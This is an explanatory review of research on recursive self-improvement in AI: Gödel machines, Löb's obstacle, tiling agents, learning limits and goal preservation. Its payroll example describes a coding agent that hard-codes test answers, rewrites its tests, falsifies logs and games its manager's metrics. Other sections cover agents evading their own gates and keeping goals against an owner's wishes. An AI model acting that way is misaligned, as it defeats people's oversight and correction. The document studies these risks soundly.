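# Self-improvement objectives in AI: the evidence on general competence and goal corruption

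## What a self-improvement objective is and what would count as evidence

Developers train most AI systems to do a task, such as translating a sentence or fixing a bug. Some are instead scored on how much better they become at learning, designing other learners or rewriting their own code. A *self-improvement objective* is any goal, reward or selection rule that scores a system on how good it becomes or how good a successor it produces. Such an objective might produce *general competence*, meaning skill that carries over to tasks, models and settings outside those where the system improved. It might also corrupt the goals that the designers meant the system to serve. Both can happen in the same system, and evidence for one does not establish whether the other has happened.

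The reasoning goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who worked alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design an even better one. Repeating this step would produce what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He added the condition, quoted by Gizmodo, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

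This argument relies heavily on Good's definition. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity must also beat them at machine design, because that is one of those activities. Real systems are much better at some activities than at others, and skill at chess need not bring any skill at building chess programs. Whether it does has to be tested experimentally. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with including skill at making improvements in the definition of *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which each improved system is also better at making the next improvement.

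### Three kinds of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" is a loose label. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the same vocabulary is used for a model that corrects its own draft and an agent that rewrites its own codebase. They also point out that "better" means nothing in any of these cases until it is defined by an *evaluator*, which may be a test suite, a benchmark, a person, or a reward model (a network that has learned to score outputs). Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. Researchers use the word for at least three different things.

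One kind of self-improving system is an agent that edits itself. A typical agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the code, prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent. The scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent that can program can change its own scaffold. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design set out in *Goedel Machines*, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The coding agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) relies on test results instead of proofs.

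A self-improvement objective can also take the form of an outer loop that selects learning procedures. An *inner loop* learns or performs a task, and an *outer loop* uses the results to change how the inner loop does this. *Meta-learning* means using an outer loop to learn a learning procedure.

In a toy example of the two loops, program A, the inner loop, searches for the number w that makes w² as small as possible. It starts at w = 1 and repeatedly moves downhill by the slope, 2w, times a learning rate, η, so each step replaces w with (1 − 2η)w. Program B, the outer loop, runs A for ten steps at each of several learning rates and keeps the rate that leaves w² smallest. If B tries 0.1, 0.4 and 1.1, it keeps 0.4. At η = 0.1, A multiplies w by 0.8 at each step and ends at about 0.11. At η = 0.4, the multiplier is 0.2 and A ends at about 0.0000001. At η = 1.1, the multiplier is −1.2 and A overshoots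 further with every step.

B has greatly improved A's performance on w², but the improvement does not carry over to 5w². The slope there is 10w, so each step replaces w with (1 − 10η)w. The winning rate of 0.4 multiplies w by −3 at every step, moving it further from the minimum, while the rejected rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one step. An outer loop finds settings that work on the tasks it selects on, and a separate test is needed to show whether they also work on other tasks.

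The third "self" is a whole research process in which AI systems help to build their successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement need not mean one AI rewriting itself; it can involve people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop at this level and allows for human researchers inside it. In that model, only part of the gain from a more capable system may carry through the development pipeline, and it arrives after a delay. For example, an AI system that doubles the output of a laboratory's programmers may speed up work on its successor by much less if the new code has to wait for review or computing time.

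### Task skill and improvement skill

*Task skill* is how well a system does the tasks it is scored on. *Improvement skill* is how well it produces better versions of itself or of other systems. In the toy case, A gained task skill on w², but B gained nothing, because it is the same search procedure at the end as at the start and would take just as long on the next problem. B's improvement skill would rise only if B itself changed, for example by learning from earlier searches which rates to try first.

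*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp to distinguish recursive self-improvement from other kinds of improvement. An expert can improve the arm's grasp by correcting its controller. If the robot keeps choosing the wrong kind of repair, its learning procedure needs to change, including which attempts it collects, how it judges them and how it turns them into updates. Recursion would also require that knowledge of why earlier repairs worked make the next revision of the procedure better, and that the component making the revisions use what it had gained to improve itself. A fixed procedure can keep producing better robots for a long time without meeting either requirement.

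Skill at coding and skill at self-improvement are hard to separate in coding agents, because editing one's own scaffold is a coding task. An agent that programs better may well reprogram itself better, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily do so. To measure improvement skill directly, they froze the part of an agent that makes modifications, let it generate new versions of a task-solving program for 50 rounds, and recorded how much the best version gained on test tasks. They tested agents from a customised Darwin Gödel Machine that had already improved markedly at predicting which papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for a simulated robot. When the researchers had these agents improve a grader of Olympiad mathematics, the median gain was 0.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that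 had been free to edit their own modification procedure reached 0.630.

That contrast is large. In a follow-up, the team moved only the modifying part to the new task, and the gain was still 0.620. But the initial grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain may come from fixing the format rather than from better grading.

Even within coding, an agent that performs well on tasks is not necessarily good at improving itself. Earlier methods used benchmark scores to pick agents for further self-editing. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that these scores correlated only weakly with the later success of the agents' descendants, so a high-scoring agent could have less successful descendants than a modest scorer.

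A run of growing gains also does not prove that the improver is getting better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give a small counterexample. Suppose two systems both score zero, and any improver would raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. If an early improver works on the first and a later one on the second, the later one looks eight times as good, even though either would have done equally well in the other's place. It is just as easy to miss real improvement, since gains can shrink near the top of a scale while the improver is getting better.

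### Reward hacking, reward tampering and goal change

Designers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they rely on a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for it. *Goal corruption* here covers three things that can go wrong when a system pursues a proxy. Suppose a company sets a coding agent to repair its payroll program. The agent may rewrite its own scaffold between rounds, and the company keeps whichever version passes the most of 200 tests, its proxy for correct wages.

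*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score without achieving what it stands for. The agent's code checks for the twelve fictional employees in the tests and returns the expected figures for them. All 200 tests pass, but real employees still get the wrong pay.

*Reward tampering* is a special case of reward hacking in which the agent raises its score by altering the evaluator or the evaluator's inputs or records. Here the agent rewrites the checks in the test files so that they accept any figure, or edits the log to read 200 out of 200.

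*Goal change* is a lasting shift in what a system pursues, visible outside the task that caused it. Suppose that after many rounds the company moves the agent to another job, summarising complaints from staff, with no tests or score. Although nothing in the new job rewards it, the agent works out which totals its manager looks at and adjusts them to look good.

The three differ in how hard they are to recover from. A company that finds hard-coded wages can write new tests that use different employees, and its records still show what happened. New tests don't help against tampering, because the agent can alter those too. Tampering also damages *oversight*, people's ability to see what a system does, judge it and correct it. The company has to keep its tests and logs where the agent can't change them, and it has reason to distrust every version it selected after the tampering began. Goal change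 is harder still to recover from, because protecting the payroll tests doesn't correct the agent's conduct in other jobs, where nobody may be looking for trouble. An agent that writes its own successors could also pass the fault on to them.

Evidence of hacking is therefore not evidence of tampering. The agent that hard-coded the wages may have had no access to the test files, or may have left them alone. Tampering also does not establish that an agent's goals have changed. An agent might edit a test because the test was wrong, as human programmers do, or might cheat on the payroll task and behave well everywhere else.

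### Tests for reading the evidence

Three tests bear on competence. Chen and colleagues' audit of 114 studies shows how often researchers meet them. In 90 of those studies, the researchers describe their own systems as recursively self-improving.

One test of a self-improvement claim is whether the gain holds on unseen tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in choosing the system. Selection alone can raise scores on familiar tasks. For example, a loop might try 99 changes, none of which helps, and accept a change whenever its noisy score beats the best so far. Under the audit's simplest assumptions about noise, the loop would accept about four changes on average, and its final score would be roughly two and a half standard deviations of the noise above the starting score, even though the system had not improved. Of the 90 studies, 54 reported results on tasks not used for selection. An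 AI assistant did most of the coding, and the share was lower in a random sample that people checked, at 45% compared with 60%.

One test of a self-improving system is whether it beats a simple baseline given equal compute. The baseline could draw many answers from the original system and keep the best, or run an unchanging improver for the same number of proposals. If either does as well, the self-improvement loop has added nothing. Only 33 of the 90 studies gave the baseline the same compute budget as the loop.

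The direct way to check whether improvement skill also rises is a swap test, which applies an earlier and a later improver to identical copies of one starting system, with the same budget, and compares the results. One study in the audit did this with two copies of a released system; the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 4 ran such a comparison with matched budgets. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) sets a similar requirement, that a successor shows recursive gain if it can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. A single favourable run is weak evidence of such gains, and only 20 of the 90 studies repeated the whole loop and checked the results of at least two runs.

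Goal corruption needs its own tests. The first is whether the score diverges from the intended result, which requires a second measurement that the loop did not use. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics study in which the system accepted new skills over 123 rounds because they passed their tests, but the target task never succeeded. The evaluator counted a reach as complete at the edge of a sphere, and the agent had learned to stop exactly there. Selection noise can also cause a gap between score and result, so a gap is evidence of reward hacking only if researchers can show how the system raised the score.

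The second measurement must also be able to catch errors that the first one misses. In a self-play experiment from the same audit, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while hidden checks found 20% correct throughout. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. Of the 90 studies, 64 did not report both kinds of score in a form that could reveal a gap.

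Next, investigators need to check whether the system alters its evaluator, using logs that the system cannot write to, and whether its designers permitted the change. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, which is not in itself tampering. A score on a fixed outside reference helps to distinguish a better test from an easier one, but 8 of these 14 studies reported no such reference governing the changes.

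The last test is whether the behaviour spreads to other settings. Benchmark gains cannot show this, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) argues more generally that better performance does not establish that a system has stayed safe. Researchers have to place the system in situations that lack the original reward and look for the same behaviour there. They also need to compare it with a copy that never went through self-improvement, since the model may have learned the behaviour earlier, in ordinary training.

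## What has been proved about how far an agent can improve itself

A proof about self-improvement can cover every agent that fits a definition, including agents that no computer could run in practice, while experiments can test only systems that someone has built. Theorists have used proofs to study when an agent can be sure that a change to itself is an improvement, and whether it can be equally sure about changes its successors will make. More recently, theorists have studied whether an agent that keeps changing itself can still learn reliably from limited data.

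### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) applied the requirement of proof to all of the machine's code, including the part that decides on rewrites. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician whose 1931 paper used formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine runs step by step and receives rewards. The designer may not know in advance how many steps it will run for, and the machine may be able to extend its life through its actions. In the usual version, its utility at any moment is the expected sum of its rewards from then until its last step. The initial program contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver deals with the environment and can be any existing method, such as an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

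The proof searcher works from axioms that the designer writes into the initial program. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory. Others cover the resources that computation uses, the rewards, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability. The axioms also include the utility function and the full text of the initial program. Including the text is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code. The machine can use these axioms to prove theorems about what its own code will do.

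The searcher runs many small programs that each try to write a proof. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they cannot insert an invalid step. They can also store a candidate rewrite in a reserved part of memory. The machine runs the candidate only after proving a "target theorem", which states that running it at a given time has higher utility than leaving the program as it is.

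If the machine leaves its program as it is, it continues the search, which might produce a better rewrite later. Suppose a candidate rewrite would speed up the problem solver but delete the proof searcher, for an expected total reward of 50. If the machine could expect 80 by leaving its program alone, the target theorem is false and the machine should keep searching, even though the candidate would immediately raise its reward.

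Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this comparison. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that the machine runs has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The proof is only a few lines long because the utility of waiting includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. The utility of switching also includes the effects of all the rewrites that follow from it, so Schmidhuber needs no separate theorem for improvements to the improver, or for improvements to those improvements.

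The rewrite is the best choice only according to the axioms, which can be consistent but false. If the hardware axioms understate how often a memory chip fails, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The utility function can also be wrong, and the machine will replace it only if it can prove that the new one is better as judged by the old one.

The theorem also gives no useful guarantee of speed. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their prior probability, which falls steeply with length. In a language with ten instructions, a program 50 instructions long might start with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so the search could take about 10⁵⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because this factor stays constant as problems get harder. The machine could later rewrite its searcher to remove these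 delays, but the original searcher must find the first useful rewrite.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful, and it may never find such a proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these may be statements that a rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber notes that environments can be constructed in which the machine never proves any rewrite useful. He replies that people could not do much about a rewrite without a proof either. That is true if they need certainty, but engineers adopt most improvements based on tests.

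Later work has kept the requirement of proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adapts a different self-improving program to Schmidhuber's design by giving it a set of axioms and a utility function that it can read but not change, and extends the optimality guarantee to it. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in program verification and language models makes it worth requiring self-modifications to carry proofs. She means proofs of general properties of the system, which can be much easier than proving that a rewrite beats every alternative the machine might find.

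### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

When a machine rewrites itself, its successor may also be a program that searches for proofs and acts on them. The machine has to evaluate that successor without knowing everything it will do, because if it could work out all of the successor's decisions, it would gain little from creating it. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, announced in *New report* (2015).

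Suppose a parent and its successor both reason in a theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference. The successor takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent wants to prove, also in T, that whatever the successor does will be safe. It could argue as follows:

1. If the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
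3. Therefore, if the successor takes action b, b is safe.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits step 2. If T proves the statement "if T proves A, then A", then T already proves A. So the parent can establish step 2 only for actions that it can already prove safe, but it needs the successor for the other actions.

Löb's theorem has a short proof that relies on three facts about provability, where □A means "T proves A": if T proves A, then T proves □A; T proves that □A implies □□A; and T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → A". The proof then assumes that T proves □A → A.

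1. T proves L → (□L → A), so it also proves □L → (□□L → □A).
2. Since □L implies □□L, T proves □L → □A.
3. By the supposition, □A implies A, so T proves □L → A.
4. That last statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From □L and □L → A, T proves A.

If A is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. Many formal models of knowledge and belief satisfy the same three conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard models become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

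Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reasons in the same theory and reports that it has proved the statement the machine needs before it can act. The machine still cannot act, because the report shows it only that the statement is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the proof will pass. The difficulty may also apply to real agents, which can write only proofs of limited length, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

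The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. If the only benefit is that later rewrites arrive sooner, the machine also has to prove that those rewrites will be good. It will choose them because its axioms prove them useful, so the proof needs step 2 again. Some rewrites avoid the problem. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent earns the maximum possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. It can prove that it should start pressing now without trusting any later proof, because no later rewrite could do better.

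A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, where the chain ends. Starting from T₁₀₀ allows a hundred generations of successors, but each can prove less than its parent could, and a self-improving agent needs successors that can prove more.

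### Partial answers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, set out this problem and introduced the term "tiling" for agents that approve successors built on the same pattern as themselves, including their goals. Their main way around the obstacle, parametric polymorphism, uses one theory for every generation, and that theory contains an unspecified whole number, κ. When the theory proves a statement about κ, an agent may conclude that the same statement holds for κ − 1, as long as κ is above zero. Parent and successor can therefore use the same theory, but the parent's assurance about its successor is one step weaker than what the successor's own proofs state. A comment under the forum post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that these agents never discover anything about κ, so no generation finds that it has reached the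 end of the chain.

Results of this type cover fairly simple agents. The same comment distinguishes maximizers, which seek the best possible strategy, from "meliorizers", which seek only improvements on a fallback plan. Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments where they can prove some basic properties of the environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) adapted the proof to meliorizers in environments described by a particular kind of causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which.

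Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also asked whether a theory could avoid a related gap. An agent that reasons in a theory T may prove that T proves A(n) for every number n, yet be unable to prove that A(n) is true for every n. Weaver showed that no consistent theory containing arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, closes this gap in every case. Let A(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T can show that it proves A(n) for every n, because a finite check proves A(n) if n encodes no such proof, and if n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If the gap were closed, T could prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, and therefore that T is consistent, which Gödel showed no such theory can prove about itself.

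Weaver instead lets an agent act on a statement if it can prove that the statement is "assertible", meaning that the statement has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem does not block this because the system has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". Weaver also proved that if the underlying arithmetic theory is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. Such an agent could act on its assistant's report without rereading the proof. However, Weaver's safety result depends on the underlying theory being sound, which that theory cannot prove.

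Another approach does not require certainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a reasoner's beliefs about mathematics as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. For example, suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for digits it has not yet computed. About one in ten is true, so a trader could sell shares in all of them and earn about 20 cents per share on average. The prices must therefore move towards 10 cents. The main theorem is that a computer program can meet this standard for any theory whose theorems a program can list.

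A logical inductor can learn to trust a theory in much the same way. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), the fuller account of the work, an inductor based on ordinary arithmetic comes to expect that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, and that length keeps growing. It can learn the same about a stronger theory, if that theory is consistent, whereas an agent on the descending chain can trust only weaker theories. The inductor never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent, because the probability it assigns to a statement that the theory cannot prove always settles below 1.

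Logical inductors also trust their own later beliefs. Roughly, if an inductor assumes that its future price for a statement will be at least 90 cents, its present price under that assumption will be about 90 cents or more. These results hold only in the limit and put no practical bound on how long the learning takes. They apply to the inductor's own later beliefs, not to those of a successor with a different design, and do not cover how an agent should act.

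In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but they note that he did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. They sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility and follow versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a plan for all situations in advance instead of deciding afresh after each observation. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for help with this research, Demski wrote that it was still far from yielding advice that was not obvious.

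### A limit on learning while changing

An agent may improve its score on the data it has while becoming worse at learning from new data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that, like the Gödel machine, changes itself only after finding a proof. But the proof only has to show that the change immediately raises the agent's utility, given the limited evidence it has collected.

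At any time, such an agent has a *hypothesis class*, the set of predictors it could learn. The paper sorts the agent's possible changes to itself along five axes, by how they affect this class.

| Axis | What the agent changes | Effect on the hypothesis class |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Its learning rule, such as the optimizer or learning rate | None, though the agent searches the class differently |
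| Representational | The features or predictors available to it | Can enlarge the class |
| Architectural | Its wiring, tools or memory layout | Can enlarge the class, depending on what the new design can represent |
| Substrate | The computer and memory it runs on | None, unless the new machine enlarges the class or can no longer run the learner properly |
| Metacognitive | Its rule for proposing and approving changes | Determines which classes the agent can reach |

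The size of a class matters because a large class can fit data by accident. Learning theorists measure this capacity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. For example, rules of the form "positive from k upwards" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single point either way but cannot make the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative.

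The central theorem is that the agent keeps its learning guarantees if and only if the union of all the classes of predictors it could reach under its own rule for approving changes has a bounded VC dimension. This strong form of guarantee requires that, for any accuracy and level of confidence, some fixed number of examples be enough to come that close to the best available predictor, whatever the source of the examples. If the VC dimension is bounded, a large enough sample gives a reliable estimate of every predictor's true error at once, so the agent can safely choose a predictor by its results on the sample. If it is unbounded, then for any sample size there is a larger set of points that the predictors can label in every possible way, so the agent may be unable to infer anything about the remaining labels from those it has seen.

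Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately is not enough, because an agent may be able to reach infinitely many classes whose union has an unbounded VC dimension. This can happen even when each class contains only one predictor and so has a VC dimension of zero.

The paper illustrates the theorem with a learner that labels points between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. The learner can change its learning rule or raise the polynomial's degree by one. A polynomial of degree d crosses zero at most d times, so this class can fit any labels on d + 1 points but cannot fit alternating labels on d + 2. Raising the degree therefore increases this capacity by one, while changing the learning rule does not affect it.

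Suppose the learner has 20 examples labeled by coin toss. No predictor can be right more than half the time on new points. Raising the polynomial's degree never worsens the best possible fit to the 20 examples and often improves it, and by degree 19 the learner can fit all of them. The learner's only measure of progress, its fit to those examples, has improved, but its predictions on new points are still no better than chance.

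A learner that values only fit may stop increasing its capacity once its fit can no longer improve. Wang and colleagues' proof that capacity grows forever covers only agents whose utility also includes a bonus for capacity itself. An agent without that bonus could still pass any given limit if nothing prevents it, but the theorem does not show that it must.

The proposed *two-gate rule* limits which changes the agent may make to itself. The designer fixes a family of predictors with limited capacity before looking at a separate set of validation examples. The agent may adopt a change only if all the predictors available to it afterward belong to that family and the error on the validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ. ε is the largest gap the designer expects between validation error and true error for any predictor in the family, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having.

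For example, suppose ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1 point, so validation error must fall by 7 points. If it falls from 30% to 23%, the old predictor's true error was at least 27% and the new one's is at most 26%, so true error has fallen by at least one point. With high probability, this holds for every change the agent adopts, even if it reuses the same validation examples, because the ε bound applies to all predictors in the family at once. In the coin-toss case, the learner would be very unlikely to pass the validation gate.

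The rule also limits how often the agent can improve. If its true error starts at 30% and the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, it can adopt at most 20 changes that each reduce the error by at least one percentage point. To go further, the designer needs a larger family, which requires more data for the same guarantee.

Applying the rule to an actual agent would be difficult. A coding agent can add a planner, a memory of past solutions and new tools, and the designer would have to bound the combined capacity of all these changes. The agent must also be unable to loosen the gates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if it can edit them, each guard needs another guard, and they do not claim to have solved this regress. Bounding capacity is also not enough to ensure that the agent can learn. They show that a learner restricted to a fixed number of memory states can lose the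 ability to learn even the simple "positive from k upwards" rules, because k has infinitely many possible values and the learner can remember only finitely many.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a later position paper, argues that the same limit affects oversight. If an agent's capacity far exceeds the number of corrections its supervisors can give, it could treat each correction as a special case and otherwise behave as before. For example, a polynomial of very high degree can change its labels at a few corrected points and leave most of the others the same. This is possible in principle under the theorem, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given agent would respond that way.

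### Statistical versions of the Gödel machine

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* relies on tests instead of proofs, so it gives up the guarantee. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to keep a weaker one by requiring statistical evidence that a new version beats the current one on a stated measure. Their method limits the chance that the system will ever adopt a change that is not an improvement.

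The designer chooses the total risk of a false acceptance, for example 5%, and divides it among all the tests that the system might run. One way gives the first test 2.5%, the second about 0.83%, the third about 0.42%, and so on. These figures never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the system runs. Each test must use fresh evidence that the system collects after choosing the candidate. Otherwise, the system could pick a candidate that scored well by luck and then count the same score as confirmation.

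Wu and colleagues ran one such loop on an image classifier. The system first proposed continuing the training at a lower learning rate, and adopted the change after accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points on the confirmation images. The next proposal gained 0.43 points on the images used for choosing candidates but lost 0.016 points on the confirmation images, so the system rejected it. On a third set of images, used in neither decision, the rejected version was ahead by only 0.04 points.

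They also simulated 2,000 runs of a system that adjusts a numerical integration program, where they knew the true effect of every change. When the system adopted changes after a quick check, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that did not help. With the statistical rule, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the system needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate each time also made no mistakes and used less computation. In further simulations, the lifetime limit reduced the share of runs with errors from between 3% and 4% under ordinary tests to about 0.2%. But almost all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the systems using it ended with lower utility, partly because they missed more real improvements.

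Dividing the risk this way makes each test stricter than the last. In one simulated case, a useful change had a 29% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but only a 5% chance if it was the tenth change tested. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from each test has limited strength, the system will almost surely adopt only a finite number of changes. The two-gate rule leads to a similar limit in a different way. In both cases, the system needs more or stronger evidence to keep improving with a guarantee.

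The certificate covers much less than Schmidhuber's target theorem. It compares two versions on one measure, without accounting for what either would lead to later. It also depends on an evaluator that the system cannot change, so the system cannot rewrite itself completely. Wu and colleagues describe two related proposals from 2026. SEA, by Biswa Sengupta, builds similar tests into a larger agent but does not prove that the whole agent remains safe when its changes alter the data it encounters. Safe Harness, by Qianshu Cai and colleagues, gives guarantees for runs of limited length and distinguishes failing to find good changes from failing to confirm them.

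### From theorems to trained systems

These proofs establish what is possible or impossible for agents that meet certain conditions, which trained systems rarely meet. Löb's theorem restricts an agent that insists on proving its successor safe. It doesn't restrict a company that replaces one model with another because the new one passed its tests, but passing tests doesn't give the assurance that a proof would. Unbounded capacity rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data, but a learner can still succeed without one. Wang and colleagues point out that large neural networks often predict well even when there is no theoretical worst-case guarantee.

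The assumptions can still help someone examine a real system. The two-gate rule and the statistical Gödel machine both need an evaluator that the system cannot alter, and both assume that the data used to approve a change represent the data on which the designers want the system to do well. An agent that can edit its tests breaks the first condition, and one that moves on to a new kind of task may break the second. In either case the theorems no longer apply to that agent, and only measurement can show whether its latest change was an improvement.

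## What has been proved about whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals

An agent that can rewrite its own code may also be able to rewrite the code that defines its goal. Most designs do not require proof as the Gödel machine does, so theorists have asked whether an agent would keep its goal without that requirement. They have proved that an ideal agent would keep its goal if it evaluates its own future in a particular way. The guarantee is weaker for agents that make small mistakes, and it does not rule out an agent tampering with its reward.

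### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification. He called such tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

A goal-seeking system chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring those results against its goal. If the system can modify itself, changing its goal is one of its possible actions. It scores this change against its current goal, as it would any other action. A successor with a different goal would usually do little to achieve the current one, so the change scores badly.

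A factory program might have the goal of making as many bolts as possible. If it makes 100 bolts a day and has ten days left to run, it expects to make 1,000 bolts by keeping that goal. If it changes its goal to making washers, it expects to make 1,000 washers and no bolts. It chooses between these options using its current goal, which counts only bolts, so it keeps that goal. It would do the same even if the factory's owner now needed washers instead.

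Omohundro also expected these systems to protect the instruments that measure their performance. The bolt program needs an accurate count to plan its work, so it has a reason not to falsify the count. This holds only if its goal is the bolts themselves, because a program whose goal is a high reading on the counter has a reason to falsify the count.

Omohundro acknowledged that the argument has exceptions. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes the goal back, so the agent can't serve its goal without changing it. An agent might also serve its old goal better by changing it if other agents can see the change. For example, blackmailers might stop threatening an agent if they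 could see that it had changed its goal so that it would never give in.

Gallow also considers an agent whose desires we know nothing about. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and later choose between outcomes A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. If it cares only about the outcome, there is an even chance that it prefers B and so should keep its desires. If it prefers A, it has no reason to favor either option, since both lead to A. If it also cares whether its desires change, keeping them lets it choose the better of two possible futures, while changing them gives it only one. If the values of these three futures are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds probability that keeping its desires gives it the best of the three.

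Gallow's result shows a bias towards keeping goals, but a much weaker one than Omohundro's wording suggests. It gives no overall figure for how often agents would keep their goals, because Gallow assigns probabilities to the agent's desires but not to the decisions it will face.

### Three ways to evaluate a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent alternates forever between acting and receiving an observation. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far. Its utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies each score by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay, so later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, the next step counts for 0.9 as much as the present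 one, and the step after that for 0.81. The highest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 here.

Each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy that will choose the next action. In a second version of the model, the second part instead selects the agent's utility function for the next step. An agent that selects its current policy or utility function again has not modified itself. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in the model, because a policy can respond to experience. For example, a chess program that plays better after a thousand games may have followed the same policy throughout.

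The model lets the agent modify itself in any way at any step, which real systems cannot do. This makes a result that the agent will keep its goal stronger, because it also covers agents with fewer options. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, which they assume correctly expresses what the designers want.

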